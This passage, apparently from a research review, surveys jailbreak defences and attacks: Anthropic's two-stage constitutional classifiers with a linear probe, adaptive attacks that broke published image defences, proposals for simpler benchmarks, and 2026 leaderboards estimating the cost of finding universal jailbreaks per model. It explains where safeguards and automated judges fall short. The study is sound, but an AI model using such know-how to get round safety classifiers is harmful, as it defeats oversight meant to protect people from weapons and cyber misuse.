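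In a separate comparison, Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the competition. Safety training alone reduced the success rate only from about 16 to 14 percent. Adding the classifier for messages lowered it to 2 percent, and adding the one for replies lowered it to 0.5 percent.

### The 2026 successor

A reply can look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the user's message. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a classifier that reads the message and the reply together. This takes more compute, so a first stage that uses less compute decides which conversations need further checking.

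The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which multiplies Claude's activations by learned weights and adds up the results, much like the linear classifiers used to explain adversarial images. The probe needs almost no extra computation because Claude has already computed the activations. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

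Human attackers again tested each design, this time with eight questions. The table counts an attack as a serious vulnerability if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Design | Added computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
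| One classifier for message and reply | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. The system refused about one request in 2,000.

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the older design's rate of 0.019. The bounties and questions also changed between some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design that lacked a probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

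### Attacks that take the defence into account

Vision researchers learned that a defence can look strong only because nobody has tested it with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and circumvented seven.

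The seven defences had made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD stops. An adaptive attacker ignores the rounding when computing the gradient but applies it when testing the altered picture. If a defence changes the picture at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random versions.

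Later researchers knew about this problem and tried to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so they concluded that researchers have to tailor attacks carefully to each defence.

Four published defences on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard keep less than 2 percent accuracy under attack. Even the network with the highest score on the standard attacks, 75.28 percent, falls to 73.10 percent under an attack tailored to it, and so ranks second.

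Defences for language models have fared similarly. Researchers consistently find ways around deployed safeguards, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026).

### The case for simpler goals

Schwinn and colleagues fear that language model researchers will repeat the mistakes made in vision and take longer to notice them. Adaptive attacks broke more than 50 published image defences, partly because outsiders could test small, public models cheaply. Large language models cost much more to attack, which may leave few researchers with the money or incentive to check each other's defences.

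Some researchers say that defences for language models are hard to compare partly because studies try to measure everything at once. A typical study collects many kinds of harmful request, searches for triggers that make the model open its reply agreeably, as a stand-in for compliance, and has a judge model rate the replies. Changing any of these parts can alter the result, so a new defence may look better only because its test was easier. Some collections also count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although not every developer trains its models to avoid this.

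Schwinn and colleagues propose breaking the problem into parts that researchers can measure separately, such as whether an attack can make a model use slurs or reveal a secret key. Researchers could also compare search algorithms by how much they raise the probability of a fixed target, without using a judge model. For defences, they recommend open models, fixed test settings and public leaderboards. Models with about 7 billion parameters would be large enough, since nobody has yet made even those robust. Companies could keep fixed versions of their closed models available to researchers for a guaranteed period.

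The main objection to simple tests is that they can differ too much from real attacks. Image defences that did well against small pixel changes sometimes failed against simple colour changes. A real attacker also faces a system of filters and monitors, which tests on a single model leave out. Another objection is that models improve so quickly that solutions to small problems may soon be out of date.

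Anthropic's tests were more realistic than the simpler ones Schwinn and colleagues propose, because motivated people attacked a complete system. But outsiders cannot repeat them, because Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of the system for security. Schwinn and colleagues propose using their tests alongside realistic ones, so their argument is not a reason to abandon tests like Anthropic's.

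### How released models did in 2026

At the end of 2025, testers could still jailbreak every leading model, but some had become much harder to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were not much more resistant, and Davies attributed the gains to investment in safeguards.

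In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI compared the flagship models of four companies in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 1,500 jailbreaks from known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance. They used 360 harmful requests about five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests about at least one kind of threat.

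The table shows how many universal jailbreaks they found. The costs, which estimate what an attacker would spend to find one by random search, also appear in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026):

| Model | Found among 1,000 random | Found among 500 guided | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
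| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

A newer version was not always safer. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biological threats, while Grok 4.3 had ten, produced with the expert's guidance. In every other area, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

The test probably undercounts successful jailbreaks. In a check against human labels, the automated judges wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the unsuccessful attempts but missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent and fall short of the threshold.

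The zeros for Claude and GPT are also weak evidence about adversarial triggers. Timm and colleagues left out GCG and all other methods that repeatedly adjust an attack to the target, because running them at this scale would have taken too many resources. They note that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models.

A model's own refusals can give little protection against jailbreaks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent harmful requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The model refused every plain request, but each of three jailbreaks succeeded at least 98 percent of the time in every area. One of the jailbreaks had already circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in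 biology, chemistry and coding.

The requests and scoring differed from those in the leaderboard, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have had a perfect score on a test that used only plain requests. Anthropic can also update the classifiers around Claude when someone reports a jailbreak, but DeepSeek cannot patch copies of its model that people have already downloaded. Anyone who runs a copy can leave out any filters DeepSeek recommends.
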